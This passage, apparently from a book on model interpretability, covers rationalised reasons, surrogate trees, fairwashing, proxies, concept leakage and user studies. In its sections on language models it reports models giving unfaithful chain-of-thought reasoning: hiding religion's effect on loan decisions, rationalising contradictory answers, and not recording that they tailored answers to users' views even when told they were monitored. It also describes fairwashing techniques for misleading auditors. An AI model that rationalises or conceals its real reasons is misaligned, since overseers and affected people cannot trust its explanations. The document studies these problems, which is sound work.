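All of those statements assume that the income threshold decided the case. Suppose the bank uses a complicated model that refuses everyone from the east side of the city. The applicant with an income of 33 thousand lives there, and the bank's refusal letter gives low income as the reason. The model would have refused this applicant at any income, even though the applicant's income is low and low income is relevant to repaying a loan.

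### A true reason that decided nothing

The letter gives a rationalisation, a plausible reason offered as the cause of a decision that something else caused. Whoever wrote the letter may sincerely believe it. An error, by contrast, can produce a false reason that did cause the decision. For example, if a clerk types an income of 43 thousand as 33 thousand, the stump may refuse the applicant because the recorded income is too low.

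An honest approximation roughly describes the real cause. If a model weighs forty inputs and income usually determines the result, "mostly your income" leaves a lot out but doesn't mislead anyone about what the model did. The bank might also justify the refusal later, by checking its records and finding that people on 33 thousand default too often. This justification would become a rationalisation only if the bank claimed to have refused the applicant for that reason.

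Timing alone doesn't show whether a stated reason is the real basis for a decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning generated after the conclusion is fixed, and notes that it can still be faithful. For example, a judge who votes first and writes the opinion a week later may report the real grounds for the vote.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for decisions like the bank's by having seven language models act as loan officers and giving them pairs of invented applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. In its written reasoning, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in the first case and a tolerable one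 in the second. The ratio was accurate and relevant, but it can't have caused the different decisions, because it was identical in both applications.

One such pair is weak evidence because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Stronger evidence comes from 2,500 applications, across which the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often on average. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. The debt ratio may well have contributed to many of these decisions, so the reasoning was misleading mainly about which factor made the difference.

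### Trees that imitate other models

A bank that can't read its own model may fit a surrogate tree, a readable tree that imitates the model's answers. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, build one as follows:

1. Estimate from the training data what realistic cases look like, and generate new ones.
2. Ask the complex model for its prediction on each case.
3. Find the split that best separates those predictions, just as a tree program would with real outcomes.
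4. Repeat this inside each branch, with fresh cases that belong there, until the tree reaches its size limit.
5. Compare the tree's predictions with the complex model's on cases held back from the fitting.

The agreement measured in the last step is called fidelity.

Even a fidelity of 95% does not determine the threshold. Suppose the complex model does use income, refusing everyone who earns at most 34.5 thousand, and applicants are spread evenly from 20 to 60 thousand. Moving the surrogate's threshold by 2 thousand changes the answer for 5% of applicants, so every threshold from 32.5 to 36.5 thousand gives at least 95% fidelity. A surrogate with a threshold of 32.5 thousand would wrongly predict a loan for the applicant on 33 thousand. All its mistakes affect people near the real threshold, who have the most reason to ask where it is.

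High fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate has found the model's actual reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's model decides only by where applicants live, and refuses the 400 of 1,000 who live on the east side. Of those 400, 375 earn at most 34.5 thousand, as do 25 of the other 600. A surrogate that splits on income at 34.5 disagrees with the model about 25 people in each group, so its fidelity is 95%. But income is the wrong reason for all 400 refusals, including the 375 that the surrogate predicts correctly.

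On real data, quite different methods can produce surrogates with similar scores. Bastani and colleagues imitated a random forest for breast cancer with their own tree and with one from CART, and the two scored 0.957 and 0.945 for agreement with the forest. They also tested whether a surrogate would expose a mistake. They trained a forest to predict whether cancer would return within 24 months and included the time until the cancer returned as an input, which the forest should never have had. Over ten random divisions of the data, the surrogate tree always showed that the forest used this input, but placed it first in only six.

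*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues, much as Rudin does, that a surrogate is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a good argument against giving a surrogate's reasons to a refused applicant, but a surrogate can still help someone who is looking for faults.

### The diabetes tree

In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani, Bastani and Kim trained a random forest on medical records to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, so that a healthcare provider could offer help early. The forest had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary tree and 0.80 for the best readable model they tried. They then extracted a surrogate tree from the forest and showed it to three physicians.

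One branch surprised the physicians. It classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol and no recent pre-operative examination as high-risk by default, but as low-risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, blood in their urine or a prescription for arthritis. None of these protects against diabetes, and nail infections are more common in people who have it. The physicians suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often, and that those doctors had already helped them lower their risk.

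Bastani and colleagues checked this on 9,370 patients over 50 with high cholesterol, from 375 other providers. Diabetes was more common among patients with no visits in the past year than among those with one, and then rose with the number of visits. This fits the physicians' explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who stay away for a year may come back only when they feel ill. Either way, a provider relying on the forest could have stopped helping patients who were low-risk only because of that help. Relying on the rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia could lead to a similar mistake.

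The surrogate worked well here because nobody had to trust it. The physicians found something odd, and the researchers could look for it in the records. Bastani and colleagues also suggest that if experts approve of an accurate surrogate, the provider can use the black box with some confidence that it has no serious bias. That inference is much weaker, because someone can choose a surrogate for its lack of visible faults.

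### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how to do this systematically. In their hypothetical case, a company has to explain an unfair model to a group of people who are suing it. The company searches for a readable model that mostly agrees with the unfair one but looks fairer, and presents that model as the explanation.

Their program, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists with a low value of

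(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the black box give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a positive prediction. Raising β gives looking fair more weight in the search, and raising λ gives shorter lists. The researchers tried 12 settings on each of two data sets and collected 50 lists per setting. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the black box, they picked the one that agreed with it most.

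| Data | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the chosen list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Rearrest, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence placed gender second in the black box for income and last in the chosen list. The rearrest list is less convincing because it is wrong about one person in four. Single decisions were even easier to explain. In the income data, the researchers found a rule list for every refused woman whose case they examined, and each list gave the same refusal and showed no unfairness among similar people.

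*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on four data sets with several kinds of black box. Simple linear models that were at most half as unfair as the black box still agreed with it more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of the time. The last figure, for credit-card defaults, is the least worrying because those black boxes had unfairness scores of 0.04 or less, so there was little unfairness to hide. The explanations also worked about as well on people outside the group they were designed for, so an auditor can't count on exposing them with new cases.

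A surrogate can match most of a black box's decisions and still show a different gap between groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that approves the same people plus another 50 women has a fidelity of 95% and no gap. Another surrogate with the same fidelity could show a gap of 20 points. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of gaps across readable models that agree closely with the black box. If the range is wide, an auditor should give little weight to the surrogate the company chose.

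*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes another check, which compares a surrogate's fidelity between groups. It would catch the first surrogate, which agrees with the bank's model on every man but only 90% of women. But the bank could build a surrogate that approves 25 more women and 25 fewer men than its model does. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 55% and a fidelity of 95%, and the auditor would have to notice that the disagreements favored women and disadvantaged men. The paper concludes that, in general, nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

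These checks also assume that the auditor can query the real model. A company might show auditors a fair model and use another on its customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out that an auditor with only one source of data can't detect this. They suggest comparing some of the model's answers with a second, independent source, even an imperfect one. In a test on census data, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

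### Reasons that language models write

People can now ask a language model for a reason for almost any decision, including a tree's thresholds. In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a small tree that flags malicious network traffic and the path one case took through it, and asked for an explanation in simple terms. Ten readers answered questions about whether the tree would have decided differently if an input had been higher or lower. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations and 12.4 with a template that listed each test.

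So the explanations helped people understand what the tree did. But they also added background claims about why the inputs matter, and the quiz didn't check whether those were correct. In one example, the language model explained a prediction by saying that *Iris virginica* tends to have longer and wider petals and sepals than the other two species. This is wrong about sepal width, which is greatest in *Iris setosa*. Even a correct fact about irises wouldn't explain why a tree splits at exactly 1.75 cm.

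A language model could probably explain why borrowers get into trouble below 34.5 thousand as fluently as why they do below 26.5 thousand. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) recommends treating such text only as a possible reason, because a rationale can be plausible without identifying what produced the decision.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt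 flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as showing rationalisation only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one than on the other, and if its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. This was true of 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

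Rewording a question might also lead a model to retrieve different facts, which would produce contradictions without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain all the contradictions, partly because they detected some of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, though they call their evidence preliminary. The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but the test detects only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so a model that gives consistent answers for unstated reasons would pass.

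In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, contested questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a clue to the user's views. When an answer followed the clue, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to suit the user.

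All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

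The study can't show that the clue caused any particular answer, but it included only questions on which the model took no firm side when given no clue. The exact rates are uncertain because a second AI judge found more disclosure in every model, though it confirmed the main pattern.

### Changing the reason

The most direct way to test whether a reason affected a decision is to change it and see whether the output changes. In the east-side example, an auditor could resubmit the application with an income of 60 thousand and get another refusal, then resubmit the original with a west-side address and get an approval. This would be evidence that the refusal depended on the address rather than on the income cited in the letter.

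In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests for language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function for random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The calculation hadn't changed, so the names clearly affected the model's answer.

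The researchers then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace the experiment. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict which edits would change the behaviour, and none of the three tools they tried improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

An edit can easily change more than the tester intended. For example, a new address might also change the length of an applicant's commute. Arcuschin and colleagues screened their loan, hiring and admissions edits for unintended changes and discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

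Researchers can also edit the written reasoning instead of the input. *Measuring Faithfulness* cuts the reasoning off partway and checks whether the answer stays the same, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as necessary only if disturbing it changes the answer. These edits test whether the model used the text, not whether the text is complete. The loan model might have depended on every word about the debt ratio, even though religion had influenced those words.

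A reason can also fail the test and still be genuine. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. A language model correctly told them that their assets were too high, but if they reduced their assets, they would still be ineligible because of the home.

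Arunkumar collected 141,750 such explanations from 20 language models and calculated whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, it could for 92% to 99% of explanations from the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and for 23% to 70% of those from the smallest. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped to find the explanations that failed this test.

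The lender's two-condition tree has the same complication when an applicant fails both conditions. A tester can see that income matters only by changing it in an application that already shows two years in the job.

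## Readable models whose inputs hide the reasoning

If changing an applicant's postcode turns a refusal into an approval, an auditor learns that the model uses the postcode, but not why. Every comparison on a tree's path can be accurate without showing the real reasoning, which may lie in what an input stands for or in the formula that produced it.

### A postcode that stands in for ethnicity

Suppose a city has postcodes numbered from 1 to 40, and a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, half from ethnic group A and half from group B. The lender used to charge group A higher interest, and 40% of group A's borrowers defaulted, compared with 10% of group B's. Each group's default rate was the same all over the city, but the two groups mostly live in different parts of it.

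| | Postcodes 1–20 | Postcodes 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 400 defaulted (40%) | 40 of 100 defaulted (40%) |
| Group B | 10 of 100 defaulted (10%) | 40 of 400 defaulted (10%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 500 defaulted (34%) | 80 of 500 defaulted (16%) |

The lender deletes ethnicity from the records and fits a stump on postcode. If the mix of groups is uniform within each half of the city, the best threshold is 20.5. Using the 20% risk cut-off from the earlier cost example, the lender refuses everyone in postcodes 1 to 20, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A tree that split on ethnicity would make the same decision for 800 of the 1,000 people.

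Postcode is a proxy here, an input that stands in for another quantity it is correlated with. Where people live has no effect on whether they default. The lender refuses a member of group B in postcode 5, whose risk is 10%, and lends to a member of group A in postcode 30, whose risk is 40%. The default rate drops at 20.5 because the makeup of the residents changes there. It would probably drop there in a new sample too, so the threshold would pass the tests for a real change point.

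A readable tree helps an inspector here, because a split on postcode is easy to notice and question, and would be much harder to find inside a neural network with forty inputs. But the inspector can't confirm from the tree alone that postcode is standing in for ethnicity, because the tree doesn't include ethnicity. Filling in the table above requires each borrower's ethnic group, which the lender deleted. Removing the postcode as well may not help if another input, such as the branch where people applied, follows the same boundary.

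Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, built a model that scores bird photographs for traits such as a red wing or a curved beak. Each score came from one small patch of the photograph, so they could check where the patch was. Scores for head traits came from near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body traits came from near the body only 18% of the time, because the model mostly used the head as a proxy when scoring bodies, wings and tails.

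This is because every training photograph of a species had the same trait labels, whether or not the traits were visible. Anything that identified the species therefore also predicted all its traits, and heads identify species well. When the researchers used labels made separately for each photograph, the figures became 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. They could measure this only because the data set also records where each bird's parts are.

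### A short tree on a long formula

The lender could also combine its inputs into a "stability score" and publish a tree with two lines: refuse if the score is at most 50, and lend if it is higher. Suppose the score is

income in thousands + 10 × years in the job − 15 if the postcode is at most 20

An applicant who earns 45 thousand and has been in the job for a year scores 55 in postcode 30 and gets the loan. The same applicant in postcode 5 scores 40, and the lender refuses. The path for that refusal is accurate and contains no redundant test, but it doesn't include the postcode, which changed the decision.

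Anyone could turn a neural network into a stump by calling its output a score and adding a threshold. The stump would match the network's decisions perfectly without making them any easier to understand.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes a similar point about linear models. Lipton calls a model decomposable only if people can understand each input on its own, which rules out models with heavily engineered inputs. In a study of clinical records, Lipton and others found that linear models came close to the accuracy of neural networks only when given heavily engineered inputs. The networks used nearly raw measurements, so their inputs were easier to understand than those of the supposedly simpler linear models.

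Lipton also describes how FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds credit models with logistic regression, partly because it is interpretable. The inputs include debt ratio and the average age of a person's accounts, each divided into ranges. A reader who sees only the model's weights won't see the thresholds that separate these ranges. The choice of inputs can even reverse the sign of a weight. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This can happen if the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

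Because the tree's only input is the stability score, an inspector at least knows what to ask for: the formula, the raw data and the code that computes the score from that data. If the formula is as short as the lender's, it shows the whole calculation. If another machine-learning model produced the score, the inspector still has to examine a black box, which may belong to a different company, as in the Austrian phone case.

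### Concepts that carry more than their names

The bird model is a concept bottleneck model, in which one network scores an image for named concepts and a second, usually simple, model predicts the answer from those scores. People can read the scores and correct any that are wrong. This works only if the score for "curved beak" contains information about the beak and nothing else. Researchers call it leakage when a score contains more. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that gets better at recognising men by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

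In an early experiment on this problem, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct answer to both concept questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities that varied with a digit's shape. A digit that scores 0.07 for "is a 4" looks different from one that scores 0.02, even though neither is a 4, and those differences helped the second network separate odd digits from even ones.

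If the second model is a decision tree, its thresholds can reveal the leak. Once a tree has established that a bird has no red wing, a further split on whether the probability of a red wing is above 0.07 can't be about the wing's colour. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) uses such splits to locate and measure leakage. The method first grows a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, then checks whether any leaf can be split further using the probabilities of concepts already tested on its path, keeping the same minimum leaf size. Any extra split shows where leakage enters, and the amount of uncertainty it removes is the measure of that leakage.

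Recent measurements suggest that leakage can account for most of a model's accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on images with 158 categories and only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A model given the true concepts gets about 12% of the categories right. Models that pass on probabilities got 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. They also identified the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so someone who checked only the concepts would have found almost nothing wrong.

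Replacing a model's concept scores with the true values can expose the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that both scored 100% on concepts and on the final answer for pictures of simple shapes. They differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as it could have, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model had relied on small differences between scores, which the replacement removed.

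The most obvious remedy is to force the scores to be yes or no. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that do this, but these models were right only 9% to 10% of the time on the 158 categories. Rounding also doesn't help if the labels identify the answer. In the bird data, each species has its own list of 112 traits. Saralajew and colleagues found that a simple model could recover the species from a standard concept model's scores 69% of the time, and rounding the scores lowered this by less than a percentage point. The best result using the traits people had recorded for each photograph was about 37%. Those records are noisy, so 37% isn't a firm upper limit, but it is far below 69%.

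Limiting each score to a small patch of the image worked better, cutting the accuracy recoverable from the scores from 72% to 43%. But this was the model that scored bodies based on heads, so although its scores contained less hidden information, they still didn't mean what their names suggested.

Other proposals change the structure of the model. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that each prediction uses only the concepts along its own path. This makes it harder for extra information to leak in, because a single flat layer with enough concepts can separate the categories even if the concepts are random. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so any remaining accuracy must come from somewhere else. The paper's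 own model showed no sign of leakage, while one that learns without concept labels leaked heavily in a similar test.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga instead penalizes wrong answers during training when the true concepts are filled in, which encourages the model to keep using the concepts properly. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73% accuracy, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and it still responded well to corrections. The two models also gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts.

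This is a good case for leakage when the aim is to let experts correct a model, but a weaker one when the aim is to explain a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong. The listed concepts may not be enough to identify a species, but if the model uses nothing else, they do explain its answer, including its mistakes.

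Because the concepts have names, an inspector knows what each score is supposed to mean and can test it. Testing requires images that have reliable labels for each concept and can be altered. Saralajew and colleagues tested another type of concept model, which passes on a list of numbers for each concept, by blurring the relevant part of each bird. The visible scores fell by only 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and a person reading the scores would have had little idea why.

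### Matches that people don't see

Prototype networks explain a prediction by pointing to examples. ProtoTree, for instance, classifies a bird with a decision tree whose tests check whether part of the photograph is similar to a stored image patch. The network calculates the similarity from its internal representation of the images, and a person may not see any resemblance. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, reproduces an example in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look quite different to people. The review describes the gap between the similarity the network calculates and the similarity people see as unresolved.

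A split such as "similarity above 0.9" is harder to interpret than "income above 34.5 thousand", because people know what income is. The network may be matching a colour, a texture or the background, and people can't tell which from the pair of pictures.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that are on average 17% closer to the input images than those of the best earlier method. It measured closeness with two automatic scores meant to approximate human perception, because asking people wasn't feasible. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that people see the resemblance.

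The pictures make a bad match easy to spot, an advantage over most image networks. To find out what a match depends on, an inspector needs to edit the images, for example by changing a wing's colour but not its shape, and have people judge the similarity independently.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

A developer with many equally accurate models can publish the one whose explanation is most favorable. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a significant result. Unlike fairwashing, X-hacking doesn't require a false explanation, because the published model may really be the one in use.

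They tested it on 23 public data sets. For each, they trained a standard random forest and used SHAP to find its most important input. Then they used software to search different models and ways of preparing the data for a combination that was at least as accurate but in which that input was no longer among the top three. A search aimed at both goals succeeded within an hour on 15 of the data sets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those. Two of the 15 concerned credit, and the search took about two minutes for one and 55 for the other. In a longer test of 92 important inputs, 20 still could not be manipulated after 12 hours.

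The software could also reverse an effect. In heart disease data, several models were more accurate than the forest but showed the opposite effect of height on risk, so an analyst could publish whichever result suited them.

These numbers probably overstate the danger somewhat. The forest used default settings, so more accurate models were not hard to find, and on about a third of the data sets nearly all of them ranked the inputs differently from the forest. In those cases the forest's explanation may have been the unusual one. Sharma and colleagues tested SHAP explanations, not readable trees, and they present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

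But the method depends on inputs that share information, and trees with such inputs are just as vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues note that if all the inputs are independent, nobody can shift importance from one to another without losing accuracy. In the city example, suppose the bank has two branches, and everyone applies at the one on their side of the postcode boundary. A stump that splits on branch makes exactly the same decisions as the stump that splits on postcode, but "you applied at the east branch" may attract less attention than "you live in postcode 5". The lender could publish the branch tree and honestly use it for every decision.

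Choosing a model for its explanation is sometimes reasonable. A hospital should prefer a model that doesn't treat asthma as protective, if it can find one that works as well. The choice becomes misleading when the developer presents the model's explanation as a discovery, for example by claiming that postcode doesn't matter because the best tree didn't use it.

A developer can also choose selectively among explanations of a single model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes a loan model for which the smallest change that would reverse a refusal involves the applicant's income and gender. The lender tells the applicant about a different set of changes that doesn't include gender. With a readable tree, an inspector could list all the changes that would have led to approval and notice the omission.

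Reading the tree doesn't help in the same way when the developer has selected the tree itself, because it doesn't show the models the developer rejected. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a method that caught every case in which a manipulated model produced a false explanation, but the branch tree's explanation is true. The inspector needs the training data to look for alternative models. Sharma and colleagues suggest running a similar search and checking whether the published explanation is typical of the good models or an outlier.

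This is becoming practical for small trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds almost all the near-best trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods. An inspector could use it to find the postcode tree, but a developer could just as easily use it to find the branch tree. Sharma and colleagues therefore also suggest that researchers register their plans before they start, including which models they will consider. A lender could likewise record how it will choose between equally good trees before it has seen any of them.

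## How people judge models they can read

Someone with the training data can search for rival trees, but most people have only the model or a description of it, and must judge from that whether its reasoning makes sense. Researchers have tested how well people do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately terrible model. It uses only race and gender to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. The model is 93.7% accurate because nearly everyone in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

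The researchers recruited 83 people online. Each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the computer scientists who had developed it. The rest depended on the group:

- 28 people saw nothing more.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's scores, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

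The extra information was all true, but it didn't help anyone find the rule. The similar candidates came with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicts every Black man will fail.

The group that saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more often wrong because they followed the model (89.3% against 75.3% on the study's measure of over-reliance). In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people wrote that something looked wrong about race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Only three of the 83 people partly worked out what the model used, and nobody got it fully right.

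The study is small, and it doesn't test a readable model, because no group saw the rule. A one-line tree that fails Black men would probably have alarmed almost everyone. Correll and colleagues did show that accurate but irrelevant detail can make people accept a bad model. The lender's "stability score", which hides the postcode, could mislead readers in a similar way.

### Three bathrooms in a small apartment

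*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only a black box. The model used either two inputs, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Every version gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

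In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The group that saw eight weights was the worst, and its average error was $129,000 larger, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't, even though the bathroom weight that caused the error was visible to them. The reported test statistics imply a modest effect, about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and about 0.35 in a repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

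In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the researchers found no such harm. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that people who could guess the model's price had anchored on it. The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing step. People who saw the weights again did worse, by about 0.35 standard deviations, unless a red message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the clear model and the black box.

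The harm therefore looks avoidable, but a warning works only if somebody knows in advance which cases are unusual. Even with the warning, people who could see the weights did no better than those who couldn't. The participants were members of the public using linear models, and a short path through a tree might distract them less. The experiments measured whether participants corrected a price, which they could do without understanding what had gone wrong.

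### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model, the kind that exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. The other five used SHAP explanations of a more complex model.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For one in ten of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Predicted income then spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

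The researchers had also split weekly working hours into ranges at arbitrary cutoffs of 30, 60 and 90, and three of the 11 participants questioned this. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the study set for them. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested a cruder fault. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared at the top. This lowered confidence in the model, but few people in any group voiced suspicions. Overall, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model, and those who saw the scrambled charts were about as willing to do so as those who saw the real ones. Some made up stories to fit the charts, much as the Colorado judge did with District N. One person thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people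 because they are more likely to inherit.

The survey also contains some of the better evidence for readable models. People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and they had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. Those with more experience of machine learning were also less willing to deploy it. But Kaur and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't say whether either tool was better than no explanation.

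### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also find a rule convincing for reasons unrelated to how well it works. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three qualities that are often all called "interpretable". A rule is comprehensible if people can apply it correctly, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they are inclined to accept it.

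In a study of plausibility, people saw pairs of learned rules, one short and one long. In most pairs, the two rules had nearly the same accuracy and covered about as many cases. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. People said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The table shows how closely their preferences followed the length of the rules, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

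| Subject | Judgements | Preference for longer rules | After a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects and showed no clear preference on the other two. The last column comes from a second group, who first had to show that they understood "and" in its logical sense. People often forget that each added condition can only shrink the set of cases a rule covers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A similar mistake may explain the preference for longer rules about cities, which vanished in the second group,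 but it can't fully explain the preference for longer rules about mushrooms.

This makes redundant tests more worrying. A doctor may well find the meningitis tree's path, which includes three irrelevant symptoms, more convincing than the two conditions that determine the diagnosis. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a tree's rules for being too short.

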